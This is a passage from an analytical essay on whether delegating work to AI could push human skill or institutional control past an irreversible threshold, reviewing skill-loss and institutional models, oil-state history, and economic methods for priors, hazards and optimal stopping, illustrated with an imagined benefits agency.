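Without such evidence, researchers have turned to models. *The enrichment paradox*, by the engineers Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, is the most explicit about how skill could pass a point of no return. It tracks human capability, H, and the share of tasks that people delegate, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The equation for capability is:

rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

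The first part is learning, at a speed set by α. People learn only from the tasks they still do, so learning slows as delegation (D) rises. Learning is also slow when capability (H) is low, because people build on what they already know. The constant ε, set at 0.01, represents what education can rebuild from nothing. With no delegation, people at half capability learn about 25 times as fast as people at zero. The second part is forgetting, which happens at a speed set by β and increases with delegation.

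When everyone behaves alike, the equation for delegation is:

rate of change of D = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

Here K is AI's capability. People delegate more when AI is better than they are, and δ adds pressure to do what others do. The two equations form a feedback loop, because delegation erodes skill and people with less skill have more reason to delegate.

The model has two stable states, one in which people keep full capability and delegate nothing, and one in which they delegate everything and have no capability left. While AI is less capable than a fully capable person (K < 1), people's starting point determines which state they end up in. When AI matches a fully capable person (K = 1), the independent state stops being stable, leaving dependence as the only stable state.

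The headline threshold is lower, at about 0.85, and comes from a simulation rather than the equations. Park, Kim and Han simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some randomness, 50 times for each value of K. Average capability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and under 0.05 at 0.95. They put the threshold where average capability fell fastest as K rose, and it stayed between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the settings.

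A curve can have a steepest point without an abrupt drop, so this method would also find a "threshold" in a smooth but rapid decline. The result may also depend on the starting point, since a system with two stable states is sensitive to where it starts. The simulation starts everyone at a capability of around 0.8 and a delegation level of around 0.1.

The dependent state can also be reversed in the model. If delegation is fixed at any level below 1, the capability equation has only one resting point, and capability moves towards it from above or below. An agency that returned to its old delegation level and stayed there would eventually regain its old capability. People stay dependent in the model because they are tempted to delegate again and because relearning is slow.

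It is unclear how slow recovery would be. *The enrichment paradox* gives a recovery time of about 78 units in one place and about 2,000 in another. Solving its capability equation with the values in its supplement gives about 92 units to get from zero to half capability with all AI removed. The model doesn't define the length of a unit. If a unit is a month, recovery takes under eight years, and if it is a year, recovery takes most of a century. The simulation replaces 2% of people per time step to represent new generations, which fits a year better. For the benefits agency, where the break-even recovery time was about 35 years, the step would be worth taking if a unit is a month but not if it is a year.

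### Testing the model against data

Park, Kim and Han fitted the model to mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. With three parameters, it explains about 95% of the variation in 102 results from 15 countries. But they used each country's internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and a teenager with internet access has not delegated mathematics in the model's sense. They acknowledge that curriculum changes and the pandemic could also have lowered scores.

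More importantly, the fit uses only the capability equation and takes delegation from the internet data. It leaves out the feedback from lost skill to more delegation, which produces the two stable states, so even a perfect fit could not show whether the threshold exists. The model's other calibrations each set a forgetting rate to match a single observation, such as the 21% relative fall among the Polish endoscopists. A model with an adjustable rate can always match one such observation.

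The paper also estimates where real AI systems stand. It divides a model's score on four professional benchmarks by the score of human experts, caps each ratio at 1 and takes the average. GPT-3.5 gets 0.57 and GPT-4 gets 0.86, so AI would have passed the threshold in March 2023. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, gets 0.96. More than three and a half years after the supposed crossing, human capability has not visibly collapsed. This doesn't refute the model, because a decline that takes 200 years would barely have begun, but the threshold is of little use as a warning until the timescale is known. Exam benchmarks are also a poor measure of whether AI can do a whole job, and Park, Kim and Han treat their figures as upper bounds. One correction to GPT-4's bar exam result lowers its average to 0.83, which is below the threshold.

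The result most relevant to policy is that required practice raises the level at which capability settles. With K at 0.9, capability settles at 0.159 without intervention and at 0.305 if people have to do 20% of tasks without AI. The second figure is 92% higher, but still less than a third of full capability and well below the 0.5 that the paper uses as its mark of resilience. Getting past 0.5 requires people to do 40% of tasks without AI. The paper's introduction claims that the 20% rule preserves most human capability, which is wrong by the paper's own numbers.

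Park, Kim and Han used two skills to test the objection that people who hand over one skill have more time to develop another. They found that this helps only while AI is good at one skill and poor at the other. Once AI is good at both, both human skills collapse.

The researchers acknowledge that existing data support their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. One test they propose is to see whether people recover their skills after AI is withdrawn. The Norwegian trial can't show whether a threshold exists, because their model and a smooth model without one both predict recovery after a small loss. A useful test would need people who had lost most of their skill.

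### Models of institutions

Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* simulates how institutions lose the capacity to contest AI decisions. This capacity reaches an "irreversibility threshold" after 15 to 20 years in the central case, 40 to 50 years with slower erosion, and 8 to 12 years with faster erosion. A threshold appears in all three cases, which Sahoo takes as a sign that the result is robust.

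In Sahoo's equation, lost capacity never returns because there is no term for hiring, training or rebuilding. Each year, a share of capacity is lost to delegation and another share to disuse. In the central case these are 8% (at full delegation) and 9%, so capacity halves in under four years if both apply in full. With steady delegation, capacity eventually falls below any threshold above zero. Sahoo assumes that there is a threshold below which rebuilding would cost too much to compete with AI. The range of 8 to 50 years comes from the assumed rates of loss. Sahoo also reports that one package of reforms lets capacity recover, which the printed equation can't produce.

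As a check, Sahoo uses US federal spending on prevention, such as preparedness and long-term planning, which reportedly fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered after the financial crisis. The paper says the 2007 figure was about 86% of all federal spending, which can't be right, because the government spent more than $2.5 trillion that year. Even if the dollar figures are sound, a budget can stay low because Congress prefers it that way, not because Congress is unable to raise it.

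Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, looks for a threshold in the law. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it, but a customer can't easily tell whether a supplier's staff have that ability. A supplier could make its claim that they do credible by promising to pay several times the customer's loss if the work fails, because a supplier without capable staff would have to pay out too often. Courts might not enforce such a promise. Under English law, the payout must not be out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, and it is unclear whether keeping human fallback skills alive counts as one.

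In the model, courts recognise that interest only where large promises separate good suppliers from bad. They do so only if people expect courts to enforce them, so expecting enforcement or expecting none can each be self-fulfilling. With values for England, the model has two stable outcomes. Courts either enforce payouts of up to four times the actual loss, which Bauer calls the permissive doctrine, or enforce only the loss itself. The dividing line between these outcomes is an expected payout of 1.77 times the loss.

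Suppose insurers stop covering AI failures, and suppliers can then credibly promise to pay only 1.5 times the loss. Expectations fall past the dividing line in the third period, and the permissive doctrine is still gone thirty periods after the insurance returns. An interruption of a single period does no lasting harm. Random shifts in legal practice could bring the doctrine back, but the expected wait is hundreds of millions of periods if those shifts are small, and about 300 periods if they are twice as large.

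A proof checker has verified that the logical core, including the irreversibility result, follows from the assumptions. Courts may not behave as assumed, however. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, knows of no court that has recognised this interest. A single authoritative ruling could also reverse the collapse at once. The damage would be limited, because companies could achieve much the same result by drafting their contracts differently, for no more than the cost of the drafting. A change can therefore be nearly irreversible and still cause little loss when the threshold is crossed. The trigger in this model is the withdrawal of insurance, which an assessor who watched only the delegation level would miss.

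### Oil states that changed course

Rentier states, the historical comparison that Kulveit and colleagues use, at least involve whole societies over decades. If people permanently lost influence when their government stopped depending on them, some oil states should show it. Several have denied their populations much influence for generations, but in some cases people regained it while the oil money kept coming.

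Mexican voters ended 71 years of one-party rule in 2000, when oil supplied around a third of federal revenue. In Kuwait, the emir suspended parliament in 1986, elections returned in 1992 after the Iraqi occupation, and the emir suspended parliament again in 2024. The public's influence there has risen and fallen, and neither change has been permanent. In Iran, striking oil workers cut off much of the state's income in late 1978 and helped bring down the shah. The next government also lived on oil and allowed only limited opposition, so the public regained power over one regime more than it gained lasting control.

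These cases count against the simple rule that people cannot influence a state that no longer needs their taxes. They are less reassuring about AI, because people in Iran and Mexico regained influence with the help of oil workers, officials and soldiers whom the state still needed.

The order of events may also matter. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil, and its voters kept control of the oil revenue. Countries differ in too many ways for one example to prove much, but it gives some reason to think that the same level of delegation to AI would be less dangerous where courts, unions and elections are already strong when it begins.

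## Turning beliefs about the threshold into the risk of the next step

Evidence about endoscopists, students and oil states can make an assessor more or less worried about delegation, but it doesn't show where a threshold lies. To judge a particular step, the assessor needs the probability that it crosses the threshold. Economists calculate this from a prior, which gives the probability the decision-maker assigns to each possible threshold level before taking any further steps.

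### From a prior to a probability

For a delegation level d, let F(d) be the probability that the threshold lies at or below d. The density f(d) is the slope of F, so it is high at levels where the decision-maker thinks the threshold is likely to be. If people have reached d and kept control, the risk of a further step of size Δ is:

risk of the step = [F(d + Δ) − F(d)] / [1 − F(d)]

The first bracket is the prior chance that the threshold lies within the step. Dividing by the second bracket accounts for people having reached d safely, which shows that the threshold is above d. The threshold hazard, λ, is this risk per unit of delegation for a very small step, and equals f(d) / [1 − F(d)]. If the hazard is 2, a step of 0.01 carries a risk of about 2%.

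The simplest prior comes from Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*. They assume that the threshold is equally likely to be at any temperature between the highest the world has reached and some upper limit. The chance that the next step crosses the threshold is then the length of the step divided by the length of that unexplored range.

Suppose the imagined benefits agency is at 0.3, where the software drafts letters and is starting to recommend outcomes. Its officials are sure that a threshold exists and think it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 1. A step of 0.1 covers a seventh of that range, so it has about a 14% risk of crossing the threshold. If the agency reaches 0.6 without losing control, only 0.4 of the range is left, so the same step has a 25% risk. At 0.8 the risk is 50%.

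This way of updating is called truncation. The officials cut off the part of the prior that they have safely passed and scale up the rest so that it adds up to 100% again. The relative odds of the untried levels stay the same, so if 0.9 and 0.95 were equally likely at the beginning, they still are at the end. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, calls this "affirmative" learning, because people find out that a level is safe but not how close they are to the limit. Diekert compares it to blowing up a balloon, where most people know roughly how big balloons get before they burst but not when this one will.

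Officials can rule out a level as the threshold only if they would have noticed losing control there. A year without visible problems at 0.6 is weak evidence if nobody has tried to decide claims without the software. A trial week without it would be better evidence. Liski and Salanié think ruling out levels in this way, called truncation, fits most real cases badly because harm can take years to appear.

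### When there may be no threshold

The risks rise so steeply in this example because the officials are certain that a threshold exists and are running out of places where it could be. If they instead start with a 50% chance that there is none, the other 50% is spread over seven slices of the scale, each 0.1 wide. The first step then carries a risk of about 7%. By 0.6 the agency has passed three slices without crossing a threshold, which leaves 79% of the original probability, so the risk of the next step is 7% out of 79%, or 9%. At 0.8 the risk is 11%.

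The officials' belief that no threshold exists rises from 50% to 64% at 0.6 and 78% at 0.8. Five safe steps therefore make a threshold less likely, but with this prior the sixth step is still more dangerous than the first.

Lemoine and Traeger point out that any probability placed beyond the levels people will ever reach can count as the chance that there is no threshold. The agency's 50% chance is therefore equivalent to a uniform prior from 0.3 to 1.7, on a scale that ends at 1. The choice of upper limit thus matters much more than it seems to. In Lemoine and Traeger's main case the limit is 4.27°C of warming, which puts the expected threshold at 2.5°C as of 2005. Without tipping points, the best policy in their model would let warming peak at 3.33°C, so the prior includes a chance of about 27% that the threshold lies above that peak and would never be reached. That chance rises to 69%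 with a limit of 9°C, the highest they try, and falls to zero with a limit of 3°C, the lowest. The risk from the first 0.1°C of warming after 2005 is 4.4% with the lowest limit and 1.2% with the highest. Lemoine and Traeger acknowledge that such distributions are "by necessity, guesstimates".

The benefits agency's case depends on the same choice. The earlier example assumed a one-in-500 risk from letting the software decide alone, a move from 0.6 to 0.8. If a threshold exists and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 1, that move has a 50% chance of crossing it. A one-in-500 risk therefore implies that the officials see only a 0.4% chance that a threshold exists above 0.6. If they had started with a 50% belief in one and reached 0.6 safely, they would still put the chance at 36%. The move would then carry an 18% risk and a precautionary premium of $1.8 billion, compared with a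 saving of $15 million. The premium equals the saving when the chance of a threshold is 0.3%. The evidence on lost skills is too imprecise for an official to judge whether the chance is above or below that level.

### Why small steps do not lower the total risk

People often defend gradual delegation on the grounds that small steps are cautious. But if crossing the threshold does its damage immediately and irreversibly, the total risk depends only on how far people go. The chance of getting safely from level a to level b is [1 − F(b)] / [1 − F(a)]. For someone who stops at b on the way to c, the chance of getting through both steps is:

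[1 − F(b)] / [1 − F(a)] × [1 − F(c)] / [1 − F(b)] = [1 − F(c)] / [1 − F(a)]

The term for the stop at b cancels, leaving the chance of getting safely from a to c in one step. The terms for any further stops cancel in the same way, whatever the prior.

At the benefits agency, with the uniform prior and a threshold certain to exist, going from 0.3 to 0.8 in one step carries a risk of 5/7, or 71%. In five steps of 0.1, the chance of surviving them all is 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3, which is 2/7, so the risk is again 5/7. The total risk is the same because the agency's pace doesn't affect whether the threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Adding up the five separate risks would give an impossible 109%, because each later risk applies only if the earlier steps were safe.

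Diekert concludes that if small steps are no safer and the benefits are worth more the sooner they come, anyone who explores at all should do it in a single move and then stay there. How far to move is a separate calculation. Diekert acknowledges that people seldom use real resources this way, and the result depends on assumptions that may well fail for AI.

One is that it makes no difference how far past the threshold people go. If a single move from 0.3 to 0.8 crosses the threshold, it overshoots by 0.25 on average under the uniform prior. An agency that moves in steps of 0.1, and stops as soon as it crosses, overshoots by only 0.05 on average. It is just as likely to cross, but it may keep more of its experienced staff. Diekert finds that gradual exploration is worthwhile only if the damage grows strongly enough with the overshoot. In a numerical example, a patient owner of a resource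 approaches the final level in several steps, while a less patient one covers much more of the distance in the first step. To stop in time, the agency also has to notice that it has crossed.

Rapid change can be dangerous in itself. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, distinguish tipping at a critical level from "rate-induced" tipping, which happens because conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. An agency that automates over ten years might keep training a few caseworkers, while one that automates in a year might lose them all. In such cases there is no single fixed threshold, and going slowly lowers the risk.

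Small steps would also help if people got a warning on the way. Du Plessis and colleagues review the most common warning method in climate science, which is to look for slower recovery from disturbances. As some tipping points approach, the forces that pull a system back to normal weaken. If a disturbance shrinks by 10% a month instead of 50%, it takes more than six months to halve instead of one. The benefits agency could try something similar by measuring how long it takes to clear the backlog after each software outage.

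The method needs plenty of good data, fairly small random disturbances and pressure that changes slowly in a consistent direction. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that it is often unclear how to check whether a system meets such conditions, and that when it doesn't, the method can give false alarms or miss warnings. An agency that changes its procedures in a few large jumps and has perhaps one outage a year would probably not meet these conditions.

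Small steps also let people stop if the benefits are disappointing. This reduces the risk only because they end up going less far.

### Rising, constant and falling hazards

Under both uniform priors, the hazard rises as the agency goes further. Other priors are just as coherent, and under some of them the hazard falls as the safe record grows.

With a constant hazard, every step of a given size is equally risky, however many earlier steps were safe. If each step of 0.1 carries a 14% risk, the agency has a 34% chance of getting from 0.3 to 1 without meeting a threshold. Each safe step makes the agency more likely to reach the end of the scale, but only because less of the scale is left.

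The hazard can fall with each safe step if the officials are unsure whether delegation is dangerous at all. Suppose they think it equally likely that every step is harmless and that every step of 0.1 carries a 25% risk. They then put the risk of the first step at 12.5%. Each safe step is evidence for the harmless view, so their estimate of the next step's risk falls to 7% by 0.6 and 5% by 0.8.

| Prior held at level 0.3 | Chance of no threshold up to 1 | Risk of a 0.1 step at 0.3 | At 0.6 | At 0.8 |
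|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold equally likely anywhere from 0.3 to 1 | 0% | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| The same, with a 50% chance of no threshold | 50% | 7% | 9% | 11% |
| Constant hazard | 34% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Every step harmless or every step 25% risky, with equal odds | 57% | 12.5% | 7% | 5% |

Diekert assumes that the hazard never falls, as do Liski and Salanié, so their policy results don't cover the last row. For delegation, a rising hazard seems plausible if each step removes one of a shrinking number of safeguards, such as the signature and then the appeal. A falling hazard seems plausible if the main question is whether the danger is real. An assessor who can't choose between these assumptions should calculate the risk under both, particularly before relying on a good record.

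Greater uncertainty about the threshold can raise or lower the risk of the next step. Suppose the agency is at 0.6 and its best guess for the threshold is 0.8. If it is sure the threshold is within 0.05 of that guess, a step to 0.7 is safe. The step carries a 17% risk if the threshold could be up to 0.15 away from the guess, and a 20% risk if it could be up to 0.3 away. But if it could be up to 0.8 away, the risk drops to 10%, because much of the probability lies far above the step. An earlier version of Lemoine and Traeger's study, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (2011), cites a similar result by Brozović and Schlenker for reversible pollution thresholds, in which precaution first increases and then decreases as uncertainty grows.

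Climate researchers disagree somewhat about how much the shape of the prior matters. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* replaced bell-shaped and skewed priors with uniform ones and found that the chance of passing a threshold changed. In the 2011 version of their model, Lemoine and Traeger found that the best policy was not very sensitive to the shape of the distribution. These findings are compatible, since a moderate change in a probability may change the best policy only a little. The agency has less room for error because it moves in large steps and must accept or refuse each one.

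### Asking experts for a prior

Climate scientists have tried to get priors from experts. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues surveyed 52 experts in 2005 and 2006 about five possible tipping points, including the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest (*Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, 2009). They defined each event precisely. For example, dieback meant that at least half of the forest's current area turned into savannah, grassland or a more seasonal type of forest. They then asked for the chance of triggering each event under low, medium and high warming, in effect three rough points on the curve F.

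Experts could answer with a range. Kriegler and colleagues interpret the ends of the range as betting prices, so an expert who answers "10% to 40%" would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, but would sell one only for 40 cents or more. A third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 100%. Nine experts refused to give any probabilities.

Kriegler and colleagues could still calculate from the answers that the chance of triggering at least one of the five events was at least 16% with 2–4°C of warming and at least 56% above 4°C. To be conservative, they weighted the experts in whatever way made these figures lowest. With equal weights, the minimums were 36% and 69%. The maximums were close to 100% in both cases, so the answers were evidence against a low risk but not against a very high one. Taking part was voluntary, so scientists who were already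 worried may have been more likely to respond.

A more recent assessment separates whether a tipping point exists from where it lies. Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues (2025), in *Status of Earth system tipping points*, have high confidence that the Greenland ice sheet has a tipping point, but they place it anywhere from 0.8 to 3.4°C. The top of the range was 3°C in the 2023 edition and rose after new modelling. If every temperature in the range is equally likely, which is how *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (2025) treats its own ranges, that revision lowers the chance that the threshold lies in any particular 0.1°C from 4.5% to 3.8%. Running more simulations doesn't remove this dependence on the range, because the simulations take their settings from it. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* ran its model with 11,000 combinations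 of settings drawn from such ranges and took the share of runs with at least one tipped element as the risk.

Researchers have much less evidence for setting priors on loss of control to AI, since they have neither located the thresholds nor agreed on which AI capabilities would be enough. Surveys that ask AI researchers for the chance of disaster by a certain year don't provide such a prior, because the world could reach that year at almost any level of delegation. Experts would first need a common scale and a precise event. For the benefits agency, the event could be failing to regain its former accuracy in deciding claims without AI within 35 years of trying to return to its old procedures. That was roughly the recovery time at which the step stopped being worthwhile.

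It would also be better to ask experts about the risk of the step itself than to infer it from their answers about levels. Suppose an expert gives a 0–20% chance that the threshold is at or below 0.6 and a 10–50% chance that it is at or below 0.8. The risk of moving from 0.6 to 0.8 could then be anywhere from 0 to 50%, which is too wide a range to be useful. The same expert might be able to give a narrower range if asked directly what could go wrong once caseworkers stop signing decisions.

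Once the agency has started to move, officials who combine experts' estimates should shift weight toward the experts who thought it more likely to get this far safely. Suppose one expert says that there is no threshold, another says that it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 1, and the officials initially trust them equally. If the agency reaches 0.8 safely, the first expert puts the risk of the next step at zero and the second puts it at 50%. The first expert was certain that the agency would get that far, while the second gave it only a 2/7 chance, so the officials should now give the second expert a weight of 22%. The combined risk is then 11%, rather than the 25% that equal weights would give.

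## Calculating how far delegation should go

An agency that knows the risk of the next step in delegation must still weigh it against the benefit. Early steps usually bring the most benefit because people tend to hand over the dullest work first, while under many priors the risk grows with each step. At some level of delegation, the risk and benefit of the next step balance, and economists have worked for fifty years on how to find that point.

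### From a cake to an aquifer

In 1976 the economist Murray Kemp asked how fast someone should eat a cake of unknown size. The cake stood for any stock that doesn't renew itself, such as an oil field. If the eater knows the size, the best plan is to eat a little less each year. Kemp showed that this plan is not always best when the size is unknown.

Kumar (2005), in *How to eat a cake of unknown size*, restated the problem in terms of the hazard, which here is the chance that the next crumb is the last. If the hazard is constant, the eater should eat at a constant rate, as the economists Loury and Gilbert had found soon after Kemp. The eater should eventually eat less each year if the hazard keeps rising, and more if it keeps falling. If the hazard is constant, enjoyment grows with the square root of the amount eaten, and the discount rate is 5%, the eater should eat 5% of the cake's expected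 size each year. The cake then lasts 20 years on average, whatever its expected size.

Kemp's eater gets nothing after he stops eating, whereas an agency that stops at a delegation level of 0.6 keeps the savings from that level every year. Renewable resources are a closer match, since a user can hold the stock steady and keep benefiting. Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation*, studied a river that supplies farmers and also supports an animal species, which dies out if the water falls below some unknown level. They applied the same approach to greenhouse gases in *Accounting for global warming risks* (1996) and to coastal groundwater in *Endangered aquifers* (2002), where pumping too much can suddenly let in seawater and ruin the aquifer.

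A manager who knows the critical level of the aquifer should never cross it, so the size of the loss from crossing it doesn't affect the plan. If the manager doesn't know the level, even a sensible plan may cross it by accident, so the size of the loss matters.

In the river model, by contrast, even a known threshold may be worth crossing. While the species survives, farmers have to leave water in the river for it, and once it has died out they can take as much as they like. If that freedom is worth more than the species, the plan with the highest value lets the species die out. The aquifer model rules out this gain by assuming that the manager cannot lower the water further after the seawater comes in. How careful people should be before crossing a threshold therefore depends partly on what they can do afterwards. In a later survey, *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats* (2021),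 Tsur and Zemel classify models partly by what happens after the event.

### Starting with the world after crossing

In *Watch Your Step* (2014), Lemoine and Traeger put an unknown threshold into a full model of the climate and the economy. Many earlier models took the loss from a catastrophe as given. Lemoine and Traeger instead calculate it from what a policymaker would do after the threshold is crossed, so they solve the post-threshold part of the problem first.

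In terms of delegation, let V₁(d) be the value of the best plan for an agency that has already crossed the threshold and stands at level d. The agency chooses its level for next year, n, and faces no further threshold risk:

V₁(d) = maximum over n of [this year's benefit + β V₁(n)]

The discount factor β is the weight of next year's value relative to this year's, about 0.95 at a discount rate of 5%. V₁ appears on both sides of the equation because today's value of the future is this year's benefit plus the discounted value of the future a year from now. A computer can find V₁ by starting from a guess and repeatedly improving it.

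Let V₀(d) be the value of the best plan for an agency that has not crossed, and let h be the chance that moving from d to n crosses the threshold:

V₀(d) = maximum over n of [this year's benefit + β((1 − h) V₀(n) + h V₁(n))]

The agency crosses the threshold with probability h, and the first equation gives the value of the world after crossing. Otherwise, with probability 1 − h, the agency stays in the world it knows. The full climate model also averages over random variation in temperature.

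Choosing a slightly higher n changes the term in the inner brackets at this rate, where a prime means the change per extra unit of delegation:

V₀′ − h(V₀′ − V₁′) − h′(V₀ − V₁)

Without a threshold, only the first term, V₀′, would remain. Lemoine and Traeger call the last term, h′(V₀ − V₁), the marginal hazard effect. It is the increase in the chance of crossing the threshold, multiplied by the loss from crossing it. The middle term, h(V₀′ − V₁′), is the differential welfare impact. It is included because extra delegation may do more or less harm to an agency that has lost control than to one that has kept it.

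Suppose the benefits agency can let the software decide claims, or can also let it run the payment system. The narrower option has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, which would cause a loss of $10 billion. The wider option has a 2% chance, and the loss would be $12 billion because the agency could no longer pay people by other means. The expected loss rises from $100 million to $240 million. Of the extra $140 million, $100 million is the marginal hazard effect, since the chance of losing $10 billion has risen by one percentage point. The other $40 million is the differential welfare impact, a 2% chance of losing a further $2 billion. Keeping an independent payment system would avoid this $40 million in expected loss even if it did nothing to prevent the loss of control.

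The differential welfare impact can also encourage risk. In 2011 eurozone leaders negotiated a partial write-off of Greek debt. Lemoine and Traeger observe that other indebted countries that expected the same treatment would have had less reason to avoid a crisis. Similarly, an agency that expects the central government to rebuild it after a failure would delegate more. Lemoine and Traeger also describe a political elite that enriches itself at the risk of an uprising. The elite has a strong reason to hold back if an uprising would take both its power and its wealth, but if it would keep its wealth, it grabs more beforehand because money becomes more valuable to it once it loses power. The owners of a company that sells AI to governments could be in a similar position if they would stay rich after the public had lost control.

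The method fits loss of control less well than it fits climate change in one important respect. Lemoine and Traeger's policymaker is still in charge after the climate tips and chooses the best response. People who have lost control to AI cannot choose a response, so the value of the world after crossing has to come from a forecast of how institutions would behave without human direction, and nobody has a good basis for that forecast. The elite that loses everything is a closer comparison than the climate policymaker. Arrangements made before the crossing also matter more if nobody can make new ones afterwards.

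In the climate simulations, the immediate differential welfare impact was insignificant because it is proportional to the chance of crossing the threshold within a single year, which was small. An agency that delegates in a few large steps has a larger chance of crossing at each step, so it has less reason to ignore this impact.

### The stopping rule

Suppose an agency stands at level d, has kept control, and considers one tiny step of size Δ before stopping for good. If b(d) is the yearly benefit of delegation, the step adds b′(d) × Δ to it for ever. At a discount rate of r, that is worth b′(d) × Δ / r today. The step also has a chance of λ × Δ of causing the loss L, where λ is the threshold hazard. The agency should therefore go on until:

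b′(d) / r = λ × L

The left side is the present value of one more unit of delegation, and the right side is the precautionary premium. L is the difference in value between staying safely at d forever and having crossed the threshold there. Lemoine and Traeger's equations lead to the same rule. An agency that holds delegation constant has no risk of crossing the threshold, so h is zero and the differential welfare impact vanishes, leaving only the marginal hazard effect. Tsur and Zemel find the same balance for the aquifer, and Liski and Salanié prove it under weaker assumptions.

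For illustration, let the yearly benefit be 10d − 5d² and the discount rate 5%. One more unit of delegation is then worth 200(1 − d), so the first steps are the most valuable and the last is worth almost nothing. Full delegation would bring 5 a year, or 100 in present value, if there were no threshold. Let the threshold be equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, which makes the hazard 1/(1 − d), and let L be the same wherever the crossing happens. The rule becomes:

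200(1 − d) = L / (1 − d), so d* = 1 − √(L/200)

The numbers are invented, and only the size of L relative to the benefits matters. The table gives the stopping point for five values of L. The last two columns use a prior twice as wide, from 0 to 2. Delegation cannot go beyond 1, so the wider prior amounts to a 50% chance that there is no threshold.

| Loss on crossing (L) | Stop at, if a threshold certainly exists | Chance of crossing on the way | Stop at, with a 50% chance of no threshold | Chance of crossing on the way |
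|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.96 | 48% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.79 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.29 | 29% | 0.63 | 32% |
| 180 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.43 | 21% |
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 0.38 | 19% |

The risks in the third column are surprisingly high. When the loss from crossing is half of what full delegation could bring, the best plan accepts a 50% chance of crossing. Many people would tolerate at most 5%, but with this prior a total risk of 5% is optimal only if L is about 180. An agency that insisted on 5% when L was 50 would stop at 0.05 and gain about 7 on average. It would gain 33 by going on to 0.5, or about 17 by going to 1.

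The prior affects the stopping point as much as the loss does. With L at 50, doubling the width of the prior moves the stopping point from 0.5 to 0.79. With the narrower prior, L would have to fall below 9 to give the same stopping point. When L is 100 or more, the agency with the wider prior also accepts a higher total risk, because each step seems so much safer that the agency takes many more steps.

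A loss of 50 or even 200 is small compared with what people usually mean by losing control. In this example, raising delegation from 0.6 to 0.8 is worth 12. For the imagined benefits agency, the same move was worth $15 million and the loss was $10 billion, so L would be about 8,000 on this example's scale. If a threshold certainly existed and was equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, that agency should not delegate at all. Even a first step would be worthwhile only if the chance that a threshold exists were below 2.5%.

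The rule is based only on the next small step, so it can fail when the danger lies mainly in the early steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the threshold lies between 0 and 0.1, and a 50% chance that there is no threshold. With L at 50, the first unit of delegation is worth 200 and its premium is 250, so an agency following the rule delegates nothing. But an agency that continued past 0.1 would face no further risk, and delegating fully would gain it about 30 on average. An assessor who thinks the hazard might fall as delegation increases therefore has to compare whole plans.

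### When the discount rate cancels

People who care a great deal about the future might be expected to delegate less, since a permanent loss weighs more heavily on them. In the simplest case, however, the discount rate makes no difference. Suppose crossing the threshold costs a fixed amount ℓ every year for ever, starting at once. Then L equals ℓ/r, and the stopping rule is:

b′(d) / r = λ × ℓ / r, so b′(d) = λ × ℓ

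At a discount rate of 5%, a loss of 50 is equivalent to losing 2.5 every year. At 1%, the same yearly loss has a present value of 250, but the benefits of delegation are also worth five times as much, so the agency still stops at 0.5.

The result changes if the benefit and the loss differ in timing. If L is a single loss of 50, incurred when the agency crosses the threshold, the agency should go to 0.78 at a discount rate of 1% but only to 0.29 at 10%. A lower discount rate favours more delegation in this case because the benefits last for ever and the loss occurs only once, but it favours caution if the harm takes decades to begin.

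### Going straight to the limit

The stopping rule determines how far to go but not how quickly. Diekert's argument for a single move, rather than gradual exploration, also appears in *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018), which considers a website operator who would like to send readers more newsletters but doesn't know how many each reader will tolerate. Readers who get too many will unsubscribe and never return. Johari and Schmit prove that the operator should choose one number and keep to it, rather than start with a few newsletters and gradually send more.

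To see why, suppose the best plan were to send two newsletters this week and three next week. Readers who cannot stand two will leave whether the website starts with two or three. For everyone else, if this plan is the best one, three must be the right number once the website knows they can stand two. The website might as well send three from the beginning, because the week at two only postpones the gain.

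The best constant level maximises r(x)(1 − F(x)), the reward at level x multiplied by the chance that x is safe. The discount rate again does not affect the choice, because every later week has the same expected reward. With the benefits and the narrower prior from the example above, the best level is 0.42. This is the stopping point for an agency that would lose all the benefits of delegation, but nothing else, if it crossed the threshold.

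If the threshold changes at random every period, a constant level is still best, but it is much lower because a level that was safe this year may not be safe next year. In the same example, it is about 0.15. This case is closer to the hazard-rate model, and the discount rate now matters. When the threshold has a fixed part and some random variation, the best plan generally increases over time and is too complicated to calculate. A constant level comes close to that plan if the variation is very small or very large.

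Cautious experiments become worthwhile if people can survive a mistake. Johari and Schmit also consider readers who may stay after a bad experience, in which case the website should try different levels until it is confident enough to settle on one. For delegation, this supports small steps where a failure would be visible and the agency could still recover.

A website can also learn the prior over thresholds by observing when many readers leave. Benefits agencies in different countries could provide similar evidence, but some of them would have to lose control first. A single society can't learn from crossing its own threshold in this way, because there is no later society to which it could apply the lesson.

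### A range of resting points

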